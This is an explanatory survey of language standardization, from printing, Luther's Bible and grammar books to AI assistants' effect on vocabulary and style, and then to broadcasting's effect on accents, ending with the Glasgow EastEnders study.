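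Readers then saw the same spellings in book after book, and some began to use them when they wrote by hand. This internalization was slow. Tyrkkö estimates that the later medical manuscripts were nearly a century behind print. One manuscript, written sometime between 1679 and 1755, has nearly ten times as many non-standard spellings as printed books of its period. Another has 27 different spellings of "betony", a medicinal herb. A few writers were much closer to print. In a treatise on the eye by the surgeon John Browne, 88% of the spellings are standard, but Browne was a notorious plagiarist and may have copied some of it from printed books.

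Finally, schools taught the printed forms as correct. Pupils no longer had to work out the usual spelling from their reading, and teachers could mark any other spelling as a mistake. Schooling thus did more to spread the standard among people who wrote by hand than to create it, though its effect is hard to separate from that of reading.

### Luther's Bible and written German

Germany had one famous text that seemed capable of setting a standard, Martin Luther's translation of the Bible. He published the New Testament in 1522 and the complete Bible in 1534, and popular histories often credit him with creating modern written German. Protestants in regions with very different dialects heard his translation in church and read it at home, and children learned to read from his catechism.

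There are good reasons to doubt that Luther created the standard. He said that he followed the usage of the Saxon chancery, his prince's administrative office, so he was spreading an existing written variety more than inventing one. In 1523 the Basel printer Adam Petri added a glossary to Luther's text for southern readers who did not know some of its words, and northern printers issued versions in Low German, the language of their region. Catholic Bavaria and Austria kept their own written forms well into the eighteenth century.

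German spelling became uniform even later. *Historical German Text Normalization Using Type- and Token-Based Language Modeling* (2024) dates its standardization to 1901, almost four centuries after Luther's New Testament. Millions of people knew that text closely, but they still did not spell alike. English spelling may have settled so much earlier partly because England's printers were concentrated in London, while German printers worked in many cities under different rulers.

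### Did grammar books change usage?

Rules for grammar became popular in Britain in the eighteenth century, after printed spelling had largely settled. Robert Lowth, a clergyman who published *A Short Introduction to English Grammar* in 1762, was one of the best-known grammar writers. Standard English today follows many of his rules, but that doesn't show he changed anyone's usage. As with "u" and "v", the test is whether a form declined before or after the rule against it appeared.

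Double comparatives such as "more better" fail this test. Shakespeare used them freely, along with double superlatives such as Mark Antony's "most unkindest cut of all." Educated writers had largely given them up by the time Lowth condemned them, so his rule mostly described existing practice.

Grammar books are more likely to have influenced the use of "you was" for one person. Lowth called it "an enormous solecism" but admitted that very good authors had used it, and it later disappeared from standard prose. That timing is consistent with an effect of grammar books, but printers and publishers could also have removed it when they corrected manuscripts. Private letters are therefore better evidence than printed books of whether authors changed their own habits. The rule had much less effect outside standard prose, and some speakers still say "you was".

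### Regional speech under a uniform standard

Regional speech survived for about two centuries after written English became nearly uniform, and much of it survives now. Baron cites the linguist Manfred Görlach, who held that regional differences had disappeared from written English by 1700. But Ellis still worried about losing the old dialects in 1871, and Sayers dates their retreat to the decades that followed. Similarly, people in German-speaking Switzerland write standard German but speak local dialects in almost every part of daily life.

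One reason is that English spelling only loosely indicates pronunciation, so readers in Newcastle and London can both learn to write "air" and still say it differently. Another is that most people in 1700 read little and talked a great deal. Both reasons apply to typed exchanges with chatbots, though the second is weaker because many people now spend far more of the day reading and writing.

### Speed, and the comparison with AI assistants

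The press did not immediately affect spelling. Some 75 years after Caxton began printing, about a third of the words in medical books were still not in their modern form, and spelling in print was no more modern than in handwriting. Most of the change in print came over the following century. It seems to have depended on a trade whose members copied each other's practices, and such a trade took time to develop.

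An AI assistant that edits its users' text resembles a printing house in that many people's writing passes through a small number of systems, which replace unusual forms with common ones. A large part of what people ask ChatGPT to do is change existing text, which was roughly the job of a printing house's corrector. In both cases, writing can become uniform without anyone planning it. London's printers reached uniformity without formal rules, and the forms a language model favors come partly from the text it learned from.

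But the assistant can make larger changes. Printers chose mainly between spellings of the same word, so a reader lost nothing when "ayre" became "air". An assistant can also replace the word, rebuild the sentence and reorder the argument, and those choices can carry meaning and personality. It is also much faster than a printing house and can revise a paragraph in seconds. A company can change how its model writes for all users with one update, whereas a new spelling had to pass from shop to shop.

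Users of AI assistants have some control that seventeenth-century authors usually lacked. They can reject a suggestion, ask the assistant to correct only spelling, and compare the two versions immediately. An author who saw his corrected text only in print had fewer chances to object, although he may have learned from the corrections. Whether users learn from an assistant's corrections may depend on whether they read them or just paste the result.

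If AI assistants follow the same course as print, edited text will become more uniform well before people's unassisted writing does. Print's century-long delay is a poor guide to how long that gap will last, because readers then had few books and people now see machine-written text every day. People may also feel less pressure to learn the new forms. A physician whose printer corrected his book still had to spell for himself in his notes and letters, but an assistant can edit those too.

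## Written records since ChatGPT: AI vocabulary and uniformity of style

The written record of AI assistants covers only four years, while English spelling took two centuries to become uniform. But the record contains millions of documents, and researchers can compare texts from before and after ChatGPT's release in late 2022. The comparison leaves little doubt that some words have become much more common. The evidence on whether writing has become more uniform is mixed and depends on what researchers measure.

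### Excess vocabulary

In *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary*, Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues (2025) estimated excess word use the way epidemiologists had estimated excess deaths during the Covid pandemic, by comparing the actual number with the number expected from earlier years. They used 15.1 million abstracts (the summaries at the head of scientific papers) from 2010 to 2024. For each word, they calculated the share of each year's abstracts that contained it, projected the 2021 and 2022 shares forward to 2024, and measured how far the actual 2024 share exceeded the projection. They left 2023 out of the projection because ChatGPT could already have affected that year's abstracts.

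An earlier version of the paper, *Delving into ChatGPT usage in academic writing through excess vocabulary* (2024), gives the formula:

projected share in 2024 = share in 2022 + 2 × (share in 2022 − share in 2021)

Suppose 2.0% of abstracts contained a word in 2021 and 2.2% in 2022. The projection for 2024 is 2.6%, so if the actual share is 4.0%, the surplus is 1.4 percentage points. If the word was declining, the formula keeps the projection at the 2022 level instead of continuing the decline, which makes the surplus smaller.

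"Delves" appeared in 28 times as many abstracts as projected, though it was still rare. The share of abstracts containing the common word "potential" was 5.2 percentage points higher than projected. PubMed, the database, adds about 1.5 million papers a year, so that is roughly 78,000 extra abstracts. Kobak and colleagues infer from this that authors used AI on at least 5.2% of abstracts. The true share should be higher, because some AI-edited abstracts don't contain "potential" and others would have contained it anyway.

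Counting several words together raises this minimum. A set of 291 rarer words gave 13.6%, and a separate set of ten common words, including "crucial" and "insights", gave 13.4%. The average, 13.5%, is the paper's estimate of the minimum for 2024.

The kind of words involved makes a general change of fashion unlikely, though any one word might have become fashionable for another reason. In 2021 the method picked out 190 words with unusual surpluses, nearly all of them about the pandemic, such as "respiratory". In 2024 it picked out 454, nearly all of them style words, such as "showcasing". A new disease gives researchers new things to write about, but that would not explain a surplus of style words.

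Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026), in *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing*, improved the estimate. Let *h* be the share of unassisted texts that contain a word, *m* the share of AI-assisted texts that contain it, and *b* the proportion of texts with AI assistance. Then:

observed share = (1 − *b*)*h* + *bm*

so *b* = (observed share − *h*) / (*m* − *h*)

The share of AI-assisted abstracts that contain a given word, *m*, is unknown but cannot exceed 1. The share of all abstracts that are AI-assisted, *b*, must therefore be at least (observed share − *h*) / (1 − *h*), where *h* is the share expected to contain the word without AI. In December 2025, 50% of abstracts contained "these", against a projected 33%, so at least (0.50 − 0.33) / (1 − 0.33), or 25%, were AI-assisted. With a large enough set of words, nearly every AI-assisted text contains at least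 one of them, and the minimum comes close to the true share.

By this method, authors had used AI on 31% of abstracts in 2024 and 68% in December 2025. For full papers the December figure was 89%, though a paper counts even if its authors used an assistant for only one paragraph. The estimates depend on projecting a 2018–2022 trend three years ahead, and such projections become less reliable with time. A mid-2025 survey by the publisher Wiley gives some independent support, as over 70% of respondents said they used AI for help with writing.

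### The web, and the reliability of detectors

*How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026), a Pew Research Center study, examined about 490,000 English-language web pages archived between January 2021 and July 2026. It used a detector, a program that estimates whether AI wrote a text. The detector found signs of AI authorship in 10% of a July 2026 sample. Many pages in that sample were older than ChatGPT, and among those published since its release, the share was over a third.

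Pages from before ChatGPT give a rough idea of how often the detector is wrong. It flagged about 1% of .com pages in 2021 and 2022, when few people had access to a tool that could have written them, and 9.35% in early 2026. If the error rate stayed the same, only about one in nine of the pages flagged in 2026 was flagged wrongly, so most of the increase is real. The evidence for government sites is much weaker, since the 0.76% flagged in early 2026 is about five pages out of 669.

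Bestvater and colleagues also counted typical AI words, such as "delve" and "tapestry", on pages published since ChatGPT's release. Their frequency rose from about 12 per 10,000 in early 2023 to 21 later that year and 26 in early 2026. Most of the rise came in the first year, but the share of pages with signs of AI authorship kept growing. A fixed list of words is therefore a poor guide to how much AI text there is.

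A detector can be accurate enough to measure a trend but not to judge whether a particular person used AI. Suppose students hand in 2,000 essays, of which AI wrote 100. A detector that catches 95% of AI text and wrongly flags 1% of human text would flag 95 AI essays and 19 human ones, so one in six of the students accused would be innocent.

Real detectors may do worse. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (Kosch, Hedderich and colleagues, 2026) reviews their weaknesses. Some detectors measure how predictable a text is to a language model. This requires the model's probabilities, which companies with closed models do not share, so the detector has to use a substitute model. Others learn from labelled examples and can fail on text from unfamiliar models or after simple edits. Detectors also mistake human writing in non-dominant varieties of a language for AI text. OpenAI withdrew its own detector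 because it was too inaccurate.

### News in 34 languages

Juzek (2026), in *AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages*, tested whether AI vocabulary had spread beyond English. For each language, he cut up to 100,000 news sentences from 2020 and 2021 in half, had OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini complete the first halves, and compared its words with those of the human originals. In English, "emphasize" appeared in 5,180 of the model's completions and 16 of the human ones.

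He then tracked the 20 words that the model overused most in each language. Their average frequency in real news rose by 15.1% between 2020–2021 and 2023–2024, while the frequency of comparison words, which the model and people used about equally often, fell by 4.5%. The frequency of the AI words rose in 26 of the 34 languages, including by 89% in Romanian and 25.5% in English, but it fell by 33% in Persian, 30% in Japanese and 22% in Korean. Juzek could not correct for yearly changes in the mix of news outlets in the collection, which could account for some of the rises as well as the falls. In the ten languages with records back to 2012, the frequency of selected AI words was fairly stable until 2022 and then rose.

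The overused words had similar meanings across languages. In 24 of the 34 languages, they included verbs meaning "emphasize" or "highlight". But AI models do not all favour the same words. In English, GPT-4.1 mini's ranking of overused words had a correlation of 0.85 with that of Anthropic's Claude Haiku, but only 0.46 with that of Google's Gemini. If people adopt a given amount of AI vocabulary, their writing should be less uniform when they use different assistants than when they all use the same one.

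### Has writing become more uniform?

The rise of "emphasize" shows only that people took up the word. Kosch and colleagues looked for growing uniformity of style in 14,262 papers from CHI, the largest conference on human-computer interaction, from 1982 to 2026, but did not find it. Typical AI words spiked around 2024 and then faded, vocabulary became more varied, and sentence lengths stayed irregular. Words got longer and papers became harder to read, but this began before the 2024 conference, the first for which authors could have written with ChatGPT.

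However, papers can each use a more varied vocabulary and still become more alike, for example if every author adds the same twenty words. A better test of uniformity is how often different papers share four-word sequences. Kosch and colleagues measured this in random samples of 25 papers from each year, using the first 2,000 words of each paper. This overlap began to rise in 2021, before ChatGPT was released, so AI cannot have started the increase, though it may have contributed to it. The overlap returned to its historical level in 2026.

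Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues (2025) reached the opposite conclusion in *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity*, based on three studies of more than 880,000 texts. *Nature Human Behaviour* published the final version in August 2026. The first study began with stories from Reddit, local news articles from Patch, and abstracts of computer science papers. The researchers scored each text on five measures of complexity, such as the proportion of distinct words and the distance between grammatically linked words. They then calculated the variance of each month's scores, which is low when texts are similarly complex.

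Variance fell in all three collections after ChatGPT's release, but the timing makes it harder to attribute the fall to ChatGPT. Computer science abstracts had been converging since 2018 and converged faster after the release. Reddit stories converged gradually after it. Variance in Patch articles dropped immediately, which seems too fast to be the effect of a tool that reporters had only just received.

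Sourati and colleagues also tested whether the amount of AI text helped predict later changes in variance. It did for abstracts, with a delay of up to five months, and for Reddit, with a delay of up to 20 months, but not for Patch. The Reddit result rests on only 83 months of data, which is not much for testing such a long delay. The test may also be partly circular, because the detector flags predictable text and predictability is related to some of the complexity measures. The researchers answer that they compared the amount of AI text with the variance of complexity, not with its average level.

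The second part of the study is better evidence of cause. The researchers took 1,000 Reddit stories and 1,000 abstracts from before ChatGPT and had three models rewrite them, with instructions such as "Rephrase the following text". They report that rewriting reduced the variance of complexity by 21–50%. When Meta's Llama 3 rephrased the Reddit stories, for example, variance fell from 0.0091 to 0.0045. But when Llama 3 corrected the grammar of the abstracts, variance rose from 0.0090 to 0.0111.

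Because the original texts were the same, the rewriting must have caused the difference. But the test assumes that people accept the entire rewrite, and those who reject some suggestions would keep more of their own style. The result is also compatible with the CHI findings, since two texts can be equally complex without sharing any phrases.

### Clues to the writer

In their second study, Sourati and colleagues tested whether AI rewriting hides a writer's traits, such as age, gender, party and personality. They used texts by people whose traits they knew, including speeches by members of the US Congress and essays by students who had taken a personality test. They trained programs to predict the traits from the original texts, then ran the programs on AI rewrites. Accuracy, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell by about 0.06 on average. For age it fell from 0.351 to 0.260, close to the 0.244 expected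 from guessing. For party it fell from 0.664 to 0.591, still well above chance.

After the texts were rewritten, the programs also more often mistakenly judged authors to be older, male, Democratic and less empathetic. The programs had learned age, gender and party from speeches in Congress, so the results for those three traits show only that the rewrites resembled speeches by older, male or Democratic members.

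Some of the loss may come from the test itself. A program trained only on original texts can fail on rewrites because they look unfamiliar, even if they still contain clues to the author.

The third study avoids this problem by measuring how strongly certain kinds of words are linked to particular traits within the rewrites. The gap between men's and women's use of negative emotion words shrank from 0.25 to 0.09 standard deviations after rewriting. Other links survived. For example, the correlation between neuroticism and negative emotion words was 0.190 before rewriting and 0.199 after.

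Sourati and colleagues describe this as selective erosion, but some of the links they count as lost barely changed. The correlation between extraversion and pronouns fell from 0.064 to 0.055, just enough to lose statistical significance. At least some of the selectivity may reflect how weak the links were to begin with.

### Does the meaning survive editing?

Nature Asia's press summary, *Artificial intelligence* (2026), says the tools in Sourati's research make styles more similar "without changing the overall meaning". *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) concludes that AI editing does change the meaning, even when the user asks only for grammar corrections. The main editing test used 86 student essays from 2021 about self-driving cars. Each student had received an expert's feedback and revised the essay without AI. The researchers gave the same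 drafts and feedback to three models and compared the models' revisions with the students'.

| | Sourati and colleagues | Abdulhai and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Texts | Stories, abstracts, news, personal essays, Facebook posts and speeches | Essays arguing for or against self-driving cars |
| Models | GPT-3.5, Llama 3, Gemini Pro | GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Haiku |
| Comparison | Rewrite with original | AI revision with the original and with the student's own revision |
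| Result | 87% of similarity scores above 0.95 out of 1 | AI revisions moved further than human ones, and in a common direction |

Both teams relied mainly on embeddings, which represent a text as a list of numbers so that texts with similar content get similar numbers. Sourati and colleagues used them to check whether a rewrite stayed close to its original. Abdulhai and colleagues checked whether it moved further from the original than a human revision would, which can be true even of a rewrite that stays close.

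The kind of text matters too. A rewrite can score 0.95 even if it reverses the original's conclusion, because essays for and against self-driving cars discuss the same things in many of the same words. In one of Abdulhai's examples, a student had written that the advantages of self-driving cars did not outweigh the disadvantages. Asked to correct the grammar, Claude Haiku wrote that the drawbacks did not outweigh the benefits. In the closest check in Sourati's research, four members of the team compared 20 original stories with their rewrites. They rated the pairs 2.97 out of 3 for similarity, but most stories don't argue for a conclusion that a rewrite could reverse.

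Abdulhai's measure has the opposite weakness. Embeddings also respond to style, so part of what the researchers call a change of meaning may be a change of tone. The models changed the style a lot even when asked for minimal edits, cutting pronouns by 31–56% and increasing adjectives by 40–87%. The changes of content don't seem to come from the experts' feedback. Although it sometimes asked for such changes, the effects were larger when the models worked without it.

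The most likely explanation is that editing usually preserves the topic and most of the content but sometimes changes the writer's position. How often this happens is unclear, because neither editing test asked the original writers whether the edited text still expressed what they meant. A change in position is probably more likely when an assistant drafts the text. In a trial by Abdulhai and colleagues, people who let AI write most of an essay were more likely to end up with one that took no side.

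### Whose norms spread

If writers converge, it matters whose English they converge on. Ugwuanyi (2026), in *AI systems and the reproduction of (standard) language ideologies in World Englishes*, argues that AI assistants favour the standard English of countries such as Britain and the United States. Their training text contains more of it than of other varieties, and the people who rate answers during training are told to reward correctness. ChatGPT often slips into American English even when asked for British. When a linguist asked it for an abstract in Nigerian English, it exaggerated the variety's features and drew heavily on Nigerian Pidgin.

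The argument over "delve" shows how hard it can be to trace a norm to its source. A *Guardian* article suggested that ChatGPT overused the word because workers in Africa had helped train it, and that "delve" was common in Nigerian business English. Ugwuanyi checked a large collection of online news from many countries and found that "delve into" was most frequent in places such as Malaysia, Hong Kong and India. Nigeria was not near the top. This is evidence against calling "delve" a Nigerian word, though online news may not reflect the business English the *Guardian* described.

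Convergence on AI vocabulary can harm people by casting false suspicion on those who already used the same words. When the investor Paul Graham wrote in 2024 that "delve" was a sign of ChatGPT, many Nigerians replied that they had learned such words at school.

The biomedical papers contain some evidence of convergence between countries. Before ChatGPT, authors in countries where most people are not native English speakers used typical AI words much less than authors in countries such as Britain and the United States. Holzwarth and colleagues found that by 2025 the two groups used these words at very similar rates. AI use was higher in the first group, at 72% of papers against 37%. But the researchers chose these words because they are typical of AI, so the result shows convergence on AI vocabulary and may not hold for the rest of the language.

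An assistant could also spread several norms at once. Ugwuanyi cites the linguist Christian Mair's "standardisation paradox", in which AI may make English more uniform by favouring standard forms, but also more diverse because it learns from many varieties of English and from trainers around the world.

*Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use* (Thejaswi, Kulshreshta and Oettershagen, 2026) presents a mathematical model that helps separate which norm spreads from how uniform writing becomes. The model represents each writer's style as a set of probabilities, *r*, and the assistant's as another, *q*. In one version, writers gradually settle on the mixture (1 − λ)*r* + λ*q*, where λ is the pressure to conform to the assistant.

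Suppose one writer chooses "explore" over "delve into" 80% of the time, another does so 20% of the time, and the assistant does so 50% of the time. If λ, the pressure to conform, is 0.5 for both writers, they end up at 65% and 35%, and the gap between them halves from 60 points to 30. If the assistant chose "explore" 90% of the time, they would end up at 85% and 55%, still 30 points apart. The assistant's preferences affect where both writers end up, but how much the gap shrinks depends only on λ. Thejaswi and colleagues also show that assistants that adapt to each user can preserve differences. They tested the model only on simulated writers, so their results don't show how large λ is for real people.

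### Machine text or changed writers?

Written records cannot show whether authors have internalized a word or an assistant wrote it for them. Suppose the share of abstracts containing "crucial" doubles from 10% to 20%. Authors may have started using the word twice as often themselves. Or a quarter of them may have used an assistant that put "crucial" into half of their abstracts, while nobody's own habits changed (0.75 × 10% + 0.25 × 50% = 20%).

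Kobak and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot distinguish AI words inserted by assistants from those that people have adopted in their own writing. They suspect that adoption happens much more slowly than insertion. The speed of the rise supports this, since adoption alone would have required millions of researchers to change their habits within about a year, but it does not rule out that some people have adopted the words.

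A fall in a word's use is just as ambiguous. According to Kosch and colleagues, other researchers found that the use of several words typical of AI dropped sharply in early 2024, after people had learned to recognize them, while the use of "significant" kept rising. Writers may have started avoiding these words in their own sentences, or they may only have deleted them from AI drafts.

Historians of print can compare books with manuscripts, but even a private email may have been written or edited with an AI assistant. Essays that students write by hand under supervision and recordings of unscripted speech would better test whether people have internalized AI vocabulary and style.

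## Dialect surveys and studies of television viewers

Linguists have recorded unscripted speech for most of the age of broadcasting. Dialect surveys show whether a country's speech became more uniform, and when. They rarely record what people watched, so a few linguists have also studied whether the keenest viewers talk more like the people on television than their neighbours do.

### BBC English

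John Reith, the first head of the BBC, hoped that radio would improve the way the British spoke. In 1926 he set up an Advisory Committee on Spoken English, chaired first by the poet Robert Bridges and later by the playwright George Bernard Shaw. The committee ruled on words that educated people pronounced in different ways, such as "garage", but did not teach anyone an accent. The BBC published the rulings in booklets for its announcers, who sounded alike mainly because it hired people who already spoke Received Pronunciation (RP), the accent of expensive private schools and the southern English upper middle class.

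The rulings had little lasting effect on the public. British people still say "garage" in at least two ways. Committee members disagreed with one another, listeners complained, and the committee reversed some of its decisions. The BBC suspended the committee when war broke out in 1939 and never revived it. A pronunciation unit took over advising presenters, mostly about names and foreign words.

The announcers' accent did not spread to the public either. RP dominated national radio for decades, yet Trudgill estimated in the 1970s that only about 3% of the population spoke it. Many more people respected it, and some listeners objected to the Yorkshire actor Wilfred Pickles's accent when the BBC let him read the national news in 1941. Hearing RP every night may have strengthened the belief that news should be read in that accent.

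RP itself moved toward more ordinary speech. The phonetician Jonathan Harrington and his colleagues measured the vowels in Queen Elizabeth II's Christmas broadcasts and found that they shifted between the 1950s and the 1980s toward those of younger southern English speakers with less aristocratic accents. The Queen's accent, one of the best known on British radio and television, was changing in the same direction as her audience's.

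British dialects lost many of their older features in the twentieth century, but the loss began before the BBC existed. Sayers argues that from the middle of the century dialects changed mainly by mixing with each other, as people moved around the country more. The direction of change fits his account better than it fits the idea that people imitated announcers, because some of the pronunciations that spread fastest, such as "fink" for "think", were ones no newsreader of the time would have used.

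### American vowels moved apart, then closer together

Labov, Sharon Ash and Charles Boberg carried out the most useful survey for judging television's effect on accents, the *Atlas of North American English* (2006). They interviewed people by telephone in cities across the continent in the 1990s and measured the vowels of 439 of them. About nine in ten American homes had a television by the early 1960s, so the younger speakers had grown up with it. If network television had levelled accents, their vowels should have been more alike than those of older speakers.

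The main regional accents had moved apart. In the cities around the Great Lakes, the Northern Cities Shift, the chain of five moving vowels described earlier, had made "block" sound close to other Americans' "black". In the South, a separate chain, the Southern Shift, had turned "ride" into something like "rahd" and moved the vowel of "day" toward that of "die". These changes were taking the two accents in different directions while people in both regions watched the same national programmes.

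Both shifts have since retreated in many places. Monica Nesbitt found that younger people in Lansing, Michigan, were abandoning the northern vowel of "cat", and linked the change to the decline of the car industry and the local way of life around it. Robin Dodsworth and Mary Kohn found that the Southern Shift in Raleigh, North Carolina, began to weaken among people born around 1950, who grew up as technology companies brought large numbers of northerners to the city. Margaret Renwick and her colleagues found in recordings of white Georgians that southern accents were strongest among baby boomers and weakened sharply in the next generation, born from the mid-1960s.

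Migration explains the difference between Raleigh and Georgia better than television does, because television reached both places at about the same time. People born around 1950 were the first Americans to grow up with it, so the Raleigh results alone would be compatible with an effect of television. But in Georgia, people of that generation had the strongest southern accents of all. Later changes in the media, such as cable television, might still have contributed to the retreat of the southern accent. These studies can't show whether they did, because they compared generations and towns rather than people who watched different amounts of television.

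Many younger Americans are moving toward a vowel pattern that linguists first described in California and Canada, in which "cot" and "caught" sound the same. The retreat is therefore not simply a return to the accent of old network newsreaders. American vowels may be becoming more uniform, but about half a century later than the popular account of television would predict.

### Television and the spread of Italian

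Television more plausibly changed speech in Italy, where most people had to learn the national language as a second language. In his 1963 history of the language since unification, the linguist Tullio De Mauro estimated that only about 2.5% of the population could use Italian in 1861. Other scholars have put the figure nearer 10%. Everyone else spoke local languages, usually called dialects, and people who spoke only Sicilian and people who spoke only Venetian could barely understand each other.

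Italy's state broadcaster, RAI, began regular television in 1954. Families without a set watched in bars or at a neighbour's home, and many were hearing Italian spoken at length for the first time. De Mauro argued that television played a large part in spreading the language, as did schools, the press, military service and migration to cities.

Television, migration and longer schooling reached many families within about ten years of one another, so their effects are hard to separate by date. In the 1950s and 1960s, millions of southerners moved to the industrial cities of the north, where they needed a language to share with workmates and neighbours. In 1962, parliament created a single middle school for all children up to 14.

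Surveys suggest that the change at home took much longer. In 1974, about half of Italians told the polling company Doxa that they spoke dialect with everyone in the family. The national statistics office, whose questions were worded differently, found that 32% spoke mainly dialect at home in 1987–88 and 14% in 2015. Because the decline was still under way sixty years after the first broadcasts, it seems to have come more from successive generations of parents choosing to raise their children in Italian than from viewers changing their own speech.

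Stuart-Smith mentions one study that compared individual dialect speakers, by Saladino in 1990, which found no correlation with their media use. Most plausibly, television helped people understand Italian, while school, work and migration gave them reasons to speak it. Chambers's example of Vincent, the boy who could not learn to speak from television, is not evidence against this, because Italian viewers already spoke a related language. Those who learned Italian generally kept their regional accents, so its spread did not make pronunciation uniform.

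### The Glasgow study

The most thorough study of individual viewers investigated why working-class teenagers in Glasgow, recorded in 1997, were using consonants associated with Cockney, the working-class dialect of London. Middle-class Glaswegians had more contact with people from England but kept their Scottish consonants. Journalists suggested that the teenagers were copying *EastEnders*, a soap opera set in the East End of London that drew about 18 million viewers.

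Stuart-Smith and her colleagues designed a second study to test this. They examined the use of "f" for "th" in words like "think" ("fink"), "v" for "th" in words like "smooth" ("smoov"), and a vowel for "l" in words like "milk" ("miwk"). The teenagers also had "hink" as an older Glaswegian alternative to "think".

In 2003 the team recorded 36 young people aged about 10 to 15 and 12 adults over 40, all from one working-class part of the city. Each person read a list of words aloud and then talked with a friend of the same sex, with no researcher in the room. The young people also answered detailed questions about television, friends, school, sport, music and computers. The team analysed the speech in a week's episodes of *EastEnders* and two other London series. It kept the project out of the newspapers until it had finished collecting data.

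Stuart-Smith (2007), in *Some data on television as a factor in accent change*, reports a very large difference between the generations. The groups of young people used "f" in 46–66% of the relevant words on the list, while the adults used it in 1% or less. In conversation, the young people used it in 22–55% of relevant words and the adults in 1–2%. The vowel in "miwk" was well established among adults, who used it in 27–39% of the listed words, but the young people used it in 73–79%.

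To find out which young people used the new sounds most, the team used logistic regression, which estimates how the odds of a pronunciation change with one factor while the others stay the same. If a girl says "fink" half the time, her odds of saying it are 1 to 1. A factor with an odds ratio of 2 would raise them to 2 to 1, so she would say it two-thirds of the time.

The researchers included several measures of contact with England in their analysis, such as visits to London and how often the young people saw or talked to relatives there. They also included programmes set elsewhere, such as *Coronation Street*, which takes place in the north of England, and the American hospital drama *ER*. If a fondness for soap operas or television in general explained the results, these programmes should have shown similar links.

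*Television can also be a factor in language change* (Stuart-Smith, Pryce and colleagues, 2013) reports the main findings for "fink" and "miwk". The position of the sound in the word had a very strong effect. Young people used the new forms more if they took part in Glasgow street culture or had a strong psychological engagement with *EastEnders*. There were also some links with contact with friends and family in England. The paper describes engagement with a favourite drama as "an additional accelerating factor", meaning that it sped up a change already under way.

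Engagement meant, for example, naming *EastEnders* as a favourite programme or choosing favourite characters from it. Simply watching the programme was not enough. The young people watched about three hours of television a day on average. When Stuart-Smith analysed the television questions on their own, those who watched more television overall tended to use "fink" less on the word list.

### Did television matter more than personal contact?

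Press coverage gave conflicting impressions. The University of Glasgow's *EastEnders turning Glaswegians Cockney says TV study* (2013) takes its title from a BBC headline. The university's announcement, *Watching television can be a factor in accent change* (2013), reports that engagement with the soap's characters had a stronger effect than contact with friends or family in London. It also quotes Stuart-Smith saying that the media have a weaker impact than "actual social interaction".

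One statement is about Glaswegians' contact with people they know in London, and the other is about Glaswegian teenagers' contact with each other. The table gives odds ratios from the first set of models in Stuart-Smith's 2007 analysis, which she had revised to include the strongest available measures of contact with England.

| Sound and task | Engagement with *EastEnders* | Contact with relatives in England | Strongest local social habit |
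|---|---|---|---|
| "fink", word list | 2.42 | 1.43 | 1.55 (disliking school) |
| "fink", conversation | 1.43 | not significant | 1.21 (going out on weekend nights) |
| "smoov", word list | 8.73 | 1.83, in brackets in the original | 3.41 (going out on weekend nights) |
| "miwk", word list | 6.25 | 1.19 | 4.55 (breaking school uniform rules) |
| "miwk", conversation | 1.98 | not significant | not significant |

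Engagement with *EastEnders* predicted the new sounds more consistently than contact with England did: it was significant in all five models, while contact was clearly significant in only two. Stuart-Smith put the contact figure for "smoov" in brackets and left it out of her summary. The sizes of the ratios are harder to compare because they depend on the scale of each question. People either name a programme as their favourite or don't, but they can see their relatives more or less often.

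The tables do not show that television mattered more than contact with other Glaswegians, because the researchers did not measure how often each teenager heard "fink" from friends. They measured habits such as breaking uniform rules, which roughly indicate who belonged to the local street culture. Stuart-Smith's *Bridging the gap(s)* ranks these habits above engagement with *EastEnders*, and engagement above contact with England.

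That order is less clear in the 2007 figures. When Stuart-Smith analysed each group of factors separately, social habits accounted for 18% of the variation in "fink" on the word list, contact with England for 8% and television for 5%. In conversation, social habits accounted for 2%, and contact and television for 5% each. Television was therefore linked to the new sounds more consistently than knowing English people was, but these figures don't show whether it mattered more or less than daily talk among friends.

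### Did *EastEnders* cause the difference?

The link with *EastEnders* may not be causal. The project's final report, *Contributory factors in accent change in adolescents*, warns that teenagers who already spoke this way may have been the ones who chose London programmes. The regression also found links that nobody would read as causal. For "fink" on the word list, watching snooker had an odds ratio of 4.77, about twice that of having *EastEnders* as a favourite programme.

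The small number of speakers is another problem. The model for "fink" on the word list used 756 spoken words from only 36 young people. Words from the same person tend to resemble each other, so they provide less independent evidence than 756 words from different people would. The researchers also began with many possible explanations, some of which were likely to fit such a small group by chance.

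The link between "smoov" and television depended on one boy, and it disappeared when the researchers removed him from the analysis. He used "v" about 80% of the time, while the others averaged around 10%. He was so absorbed in *EastEnders* that he named Walford, its fictional London borough, as a real place. The 2013 paper covers only the other two sounds.

A more serious doubt comes from the second year of recordings, when the team returned to 23 of the young people and ran a preliminary analysis of "fink" using only the television questions. Those who named *EastEnders* or its characters as favourites now used "fink" less than the others. Those who liked two other London series, the police drama *The Bill* and the comedy *Only Fools and Horses*, used it more. Many of the young people had changed their favourites since the first year, but their pronunciation had stayed much the same. Engagement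 with a particular programme may therefore be too unstable to explain a lasting habit of speech.

Some of the evidence favours an effect of television. Liking northern English or American programmes either had no link with the new sounds or went with using them less, so enjoying television does not alone explain the pattern. The vowels the team measured had no link with *EastEnders* either, but they varied little with any social factor in this group, which makes them a weak comparison. Loss of the "r" in words like "car" is a better comparison. It has been under way in Glasgow for about a century without anyone attributing it to television, yet in the word lists it too was linked to engagement with television. Either television was also speeding up this older change, or engagement was a sign of some other difference between the teenagers.

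Nobody has shown how *EastEnders* might have affected pronunciation. The researchers found no sign of deliberate copying, and the boys struggled to imitate one of the actors when asked. The more often viewers watched *EastEnders*, the less they liked a recording of a London accent, which contradicts Trudgill's idea that television softens viewers' attitudes. The sounds also don't seem to have spread through catchphrases. In 18 conversations, Stuart-Smith found no catchphrases or single words borrowed from television, and 13 of the 36 young people never mentioned television. Many of the teenagers also said "fink" more often than several of the soap's characters.

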